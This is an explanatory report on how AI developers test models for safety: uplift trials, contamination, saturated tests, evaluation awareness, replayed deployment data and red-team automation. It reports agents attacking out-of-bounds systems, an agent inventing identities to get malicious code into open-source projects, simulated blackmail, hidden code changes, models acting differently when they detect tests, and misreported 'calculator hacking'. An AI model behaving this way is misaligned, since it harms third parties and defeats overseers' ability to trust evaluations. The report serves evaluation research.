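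### Why high test scores need not mean uplift

Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their strong results on biology tests, so the small effect needs explaining. One reason may be that specialists write the test questions. Unlike a specialist, a novice may have trouble knowing what to ask and recognising a wrong answer, so a model can score well on the tests and still be of little use to a beginner.

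Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. During the trial, the internet group became more convinced that language models would have helped, while the group that had them became less convinced of their usefulness.

The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for another task. People with language models made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Better prompting might have helped them, since 40% never uploaded an image. However, those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

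Finally, uplift depends on what a novice could do without the model. If a model answers 90% of a test correctly and a novice with a search engine answers 85%, the model adds only five percentage points despite its high score. OpenAI's thresholds compare Astra with specialists, which measures Astra's knowledge but not how much more a novice could do with it than without it.

None of this shows how much newer models help. GPT-5 became available to the participants only in August, late in the trial, which ended before any of the 2026 models were released. Newer models may produce correct sequences where the older ones failed, and people have had more practice using AI models. Agents and laboratory automation could also take over some of the work novices found difficult. However, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker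 would have to arrange all of that, so success in the trial would still have fallen well short of making a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

Developers can't base each release decision on a trial like this. It took eight weeks to run and another six months to be published, and by then developers had newer models. But it could make the other layers more informative. If researchers repeated it with a newer model and found a clear effect, they could compare the two generations' automated scores to get a first idea of which scores accompany real uplift. Developers' current thresholds rest on expert opinion rather than such a measurement.

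### A case outside biology: agents that exceed their instructions

Results from different layers can conflict just as sharply when they concern an AI agent's behaviour. OpenAI tested whether Astra would cheat on very difficult hacking exercises by attacking a nearby out-of-bounds system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack of this kind in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in none. OpenAI cautioned that the test included only two out-of-bounds systems, so it provides little evidence about other situations.

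The UK's AI Security Institute then found the behaviour in a different setting. It set up simulated cybersecurity exercises that were hard, in which earlier attempts had failed and the agent seemed to have internet access by accident. Other language models simulated the software tools, using an internal version of Petri, so no real system was at risk. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities to win developers' trust and get malicious code accepted.

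This happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A clear instruction therefore nearly eliminated the problem in this test, but users who don't foresee the problem won't think to give one.

OpenAI says the institute based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, but doesn't identify them. The institute had published a report in August 2026 on unsanctioned actions by AI agents, but OpenAI doesn't say that the test came from that report. Real incidents can also change a developer's judgement without producing a new score. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

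Astra often considered in its reasoning that the institute's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out the environment's flaws. This is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the 12% is much weaker evidence about what it would do on a real network. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went beyond their instructions. When OpenAI released the model, the institute was still running experiments on how much Astra's suspicion had affected its actions.

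## Why repeatable tests lose value and how they are renewed

A test can lose its value if the model recognises it, because the model may then behave differently. GPT-6 Astra, for example, suspected that its surroundings were simulated. A test built from red-team findings can also stop measuring the risk if the developer trained the model on those findings or near copies, if the prompts leaked into the training data, or if nearly every model now passes. In any of these cases, a low failure rate may reveal little about how the model treats its users.

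### Training on the findings

Repairing a failure by training the model on examples of it can improve the model's results on one test but not on others. Anthropic tried this with a test in which Claude, acting as an agent in a simulated dilemma, could resort to blackmail. *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test significantly reduced the blackmail rate but didn't improve Claude's results on a separate automated assessment that the company had kept out of the training. In a longer account, Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

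Other training material worked better. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved Claude's behaviour on tests that looked nothing like them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar idea. Documents meant to encourage good or bad behaviour changed a model's results on tests that resembled them. But the two kinds of document led to about the same behaviour in ordinary chat, and neither made a detectable difference on agent tasks.

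Training close to a test can still fix the problem the test measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. The fixed set alone couldn't have shown that the improvement extended to real users.

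### An illustration: one repair, measured twice

Suppose a model fails on 40 of 200 independent prompts (20%). After the developer trains it on those failures, it fails on two of the same 200 prompts (1%). Red teamers who haven't seen the original prompts then write 200 new requests of the same kind, and the retrained model fails on 24 of them (12%).

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the repair fix the failures the team knew about? | Nearly all of them: the rate fell from 20% to 1% |
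| How often does the repaired model fail on new requests of this kind? | 12% |
| How much did the repair help beyond the original prompts? | Unknown until someone runs the old model on the new prompts |

If the new prompts resemble what users ask, the developer should use the 12% failure rate to decide whether the model is ready. At that rate, 50,000 such requests would produce 6,000 failures, compared with 500 at a 1% rate. The 95% interval around the 12% runs from about 8% to 17%, so chance can't explain the gap between the two rates.

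The third question matters because the new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones. If the old model fails on 20% of the new prompts, the repair removed 40% of the failures on them, compared with 95% on the original prompts. If the old model fails on only 12%, the repair probably only taught the model to handle the original prompts. Once the developer trains on the 24 new failures, the second set becomes a regression test too, and the red teamers have to write a third set.

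### Prompts that leak into training data

Developers train models on text from the web, which includes published tests and their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another question from the same test as leaked only if the model wrote it out with any options and the reference answer, when none of this was in the input.

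Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. It also copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA ones. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction probably penalises ERNIE for some problems it could have solved unaided, but exact matching also misses items that it memorised and didn't reproduce.

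The paper also reports signs of leaks in a finished agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In nine of 63 tasks, an automatic judge found that the agent stated rules that existed only in the hidden grading scripts, compared with one of 63 for its predecessor. In a separate experiment, changing some details of 89 familiar programming tasks lowered the agent's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%. The second result is weaker evidence of leaks, because some of the changed tasks may be harder.

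Published sets of harmful prompts can leak in the same way, although none of these tests measures harmful answers. A model could then learn to refuse the published wording and still answer a new request for the same thing. Even a small leak may matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found a measurable effect from a single copy of a mathematics test in the training data.

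Checking whether a test leaked into a model's training data can't fully rule out a leak. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites a case in which a short later stage of training hid an earlier leak. It also cites evidence that checks can raise false alarms, because models can complete passages word for word without having trained on them.

### Saturated tests

By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models were getting almost perfect scores on its standard set of requests for forbidden content. OpenAI wrote that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety, and planned to stop publishing it in favour of a harder set of longer conversations that resemble real use. That October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* expanded the harder set to cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and signs of delusion or mania.

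Parts of the replacement soon approached saturation as well. In the scores OpenAI published for GPT-5.2 in December, both the Instant and Thinking versions scored 100% on extremism. On the mental health tests, the Instant version scored 99.5%, up from 88.3% for GPT-5.1. The Thinking version rose from 68.4% to 91.5%, so it still had some room to improve.

OpenAI had built the harder set around cases that its existing models handled badly. That restores room for improvement, but the company warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average use. The prompts also may not show whether a problem is growing or shrinking. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after OpenAI released a new model. Results on the hard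 prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, about as many as guessing would. Replaying ordinary conversations with the new model correctly predicted it in 12.

There are only thirteen cases, but a plausible explanation is that a new model can improve on the hard prompts, which are past failures of older models, while getting worse elsewhere.

### Models that recognise the test

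Williams and colleagues also showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of the real conversations as evaluations, and 99% to 100% of those from six groups of conventional tests. Two of the six groups were private to OpenAI, so familiarity with published prompts can't fully explain this. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

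A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it answers. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 27% of conversations that tested for scheming (secretly working against its developer), compared with about 0.02% of real conversations. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples.

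Counting how often a model remarks, unprompted, that it is being tested can give the wrong trend. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Anthropic relied on such unprompted remarks to measure the improvements it reported for Petri 2.0.

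*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. It describes a September 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which reasoning about being evaluated caused models to take fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement measured after training against scheming may therefore come from models recognising the tests. Later work found that such reasoning made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, while another study of open models found only small effects on their answers. Training on documents that describe how evaluations work can also make models score as safer, even when they don't mention a test.

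*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the introduction mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. This result is weak support for the researchers' argument that tests make models look safer than they are, because the models were at least as careful when told that the situation was real. It does show how easily a few words can change a failure rate. The results also depended on the scoring method, with 21 of 140 comparisons showing significant effects under a judge model and one under a keyword rule.

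### Tests drawn from real usage

A more convincing way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this:

1. Software draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying information.
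2. It deletes the current model's last answer, and the new model writes its own.
3. Judge models search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
4. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations and compares it with the forecast.

GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real ones. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, only 11 of 20 categories had a forecast that was more accurate than assuming the rate would stay the same. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed considerably, eight did. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues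 attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and OpenAI can fix these differences.

What the method misses is harder to fix. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and old conversations can't contain requests that people will make only once a model has a new ability. OpenAI therefore still considers red teaming necessary.

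Outsiders also lack access to the conversations, though OpenAI notes in a companion post that governments and independent researchers need realistic tests too. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for the company's recent data. Results from WildChat are therefore accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to reveal a small change between two models.

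### When one model family writes, answers and judges

Replay takes its prompts from people, but OpenAI used GPT-5 to judge the answers of GPT-5 models. It used the same judge before and after each release, so the forecast would still look accurate if GPT-5 made the same error in both counts. OpenAI had validated its judges earlier and acknowledges that they may be imperfect.

The risk is greater when models from one family also write the prompts. Suppose they all learned an outdated rule about voter registration. One writes a question with that rule as the reference answer, another gives that answer, and a third marks it correct. The failure rate would be 0%, and running more prompts or repeating the test would only make the result look more reliable.

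A team can look for such blind spots by changing one part of the test at a time. First, judges from another company and human specialists score the same answers. If they find failures that the original judge passed, the judging is at least part of the problem. Next, people write prompts on the same subjects without seeing the generated ones, and the team scores both sets with the same judges. A higher failure rate on the human prompts may mean that the generated ones miss a weak area, or only that the human prompts are harder. Someone has to read the additional failures to find out which.

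Models from other companies and human reviewers can also be wrong. Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found with judge models. When OpenAI had people assess the same factual claims as one of its judge models, the people agreed with the model 75% of the time. Staff read the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to be better than the people at spotting errors.

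Companies can also exchange whole tests. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety evaluations on each other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). Each model was therefore tested with prompts and scoring rules that its developer didn't design, which is useful even if both companies' tests have faults.

### Separating, hiding and replacing prompts

To keep training from spoiling its measurements, a developer can divide new findings as they arrive between a regression set, which it may train on, and a measurement set, which it may not. It has to divide them before anyone generates variants. Otherwise, variants of one seed prompt could end up in both sets, and the developer would be training on near copies of the measurement prompts. The drawback is that the developer knowingly leaves some failures out of training. That would be hard to justify for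 a severe failure, so the developer should train on that finding and ask red teamers for new measurement prompts.

Keeping the sets apart also takes discipline. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that training can in many ways affect behaviour that a developer meant to reserve for measurement. It also argues, without measuring the effect, that training on tests that tempt a model to misbehave, or on examples that resemble them, might make the model better at recognising tests.

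Keeping prompts private protects them from leaking through the web, but outsiders then can't check whether the prompts are sensible. Sending them to another company's model also reveals them to that company. Secrecy doesn't make a test realistic either, since GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's two private tests as tests about 99% of the time. Better scenarios can help make tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 rarely said it was convinced that it was in a safety evaluation.

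Another remedy is to write new prompts on a schedule, for example before each major release. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether this reduces memorisation. The researchers hid one wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked three frontier models to reconstruct it, which is very hard without having seen the question before. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

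*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared generated harmful prompts with AIR-Bench, a fixed set curated by people. The system started from the names of 314 risk categories, wrote prompts for each, tried them on the target model, and revised or replaced those that failed to draw out a harmful answer. The generated prompts were about as varied in meaning as the human ones and had higher attack success rates across the 43 broader risk groups. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, the rate was 90%, compared with 21% on the fixed set.

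Those two figures measure different things, because AutoRedTeamer kept adapting its prompts to the target, whereas AIR-Bench's prompts stayed the same. The 90% therefore shows that a model can pass most of a fixed set and still be easy to attack, but not that it fails on 90% of harmful requests or that AIR-Bench had lost its value. To measure models with such adapted prompts, a team would have to freeze the prompts and run them on models that weren't used to select them. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the capabilities and biases of the models inside AutoRedTeamer limit the prompts it can produce, so each regenerated set can have the same blind spot.

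Specialists also have to check each new set, and its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A team can preserve some continuity by running the old and new sets on the same model at the changeover. If that model fails on 4% of the old set and 9% of the new one, readers know the increase came from the change of test.

Retiring a saturated test set ends a series of results that may go back years. But rerunning it takes few resources, so a team can stop using it to compare models and keep it as a regression test.

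### Keeping time for fresh probing

New prompts about known failures still leave other failures undiscovered. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on its blackmail tests, researchers explored other simulated workplaces where an agent's failure could plausibly do harm. Their post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes four new kinds of failure, including cases where an agent altered records or hid a change to code. The blackmail tests couldn't have measured any of these. Zhou and colleagues, citing work from 2024, note that human experts sometimes still outperform automated methods.

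The results of human red teaming also go out of date. After a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025) described them as a snapshot rather than an assurance of safety, and concluded that tracking changes requires regular exercises. It suggested measuring how much testers had to alter a successful prompt to get past the safeguards of a different version of the model. Results also vary with the testers, so a team that wants to see a trend needs some of the same people each time, along with newcomers who may notice different problems.

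### What automation does to the testers

Experienced testers are easier to keep if the work doesn't exhaust them. Red teamers read disturbing material, and writing many similar harmful prompts is tiring. People from marginalised groups may face an extra burden when organisers expect them to draw on their own experience. Automation can spare testers some of this exposure and repetition, which is a strong argument for using it.

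*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* accepts that these harms are real but argues that removing people is the wrong response. Its main evidence is a comparison with social media moderation. Companies automated moderation partly to save money, and the emphasis on speed put pressure on the remaining moderators, who often got no better support. Many left, and some sued. The software could also wrongly flag acceptable posts, for example about LGBTQ+ issues, which gave moderators more to review. The paper warns that red teamers could similarly lose opportunities to develop expertise and influence over what they test.

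The comparison is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure whether red teamers lose skill or feel worse when software takes over part of their work. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe a workshop they organised to look for ways to expand red teaming while protecting testers' expertise and well-being. Their ideas include shared libraries of scenarios and methods for checking automated tests against expert judgement.

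How much automation helps testers depends on which tasks a team automates. Software can write variations of an expert's prompt, so the expert supplies the original idea without doing the repetitive work. *Effective Automation* also suggests training newcomers on gradually more severe material, and turning realistic images into drawings so that testers can judge them with less distress. But if people only check what the software flags, they still see the worst material.
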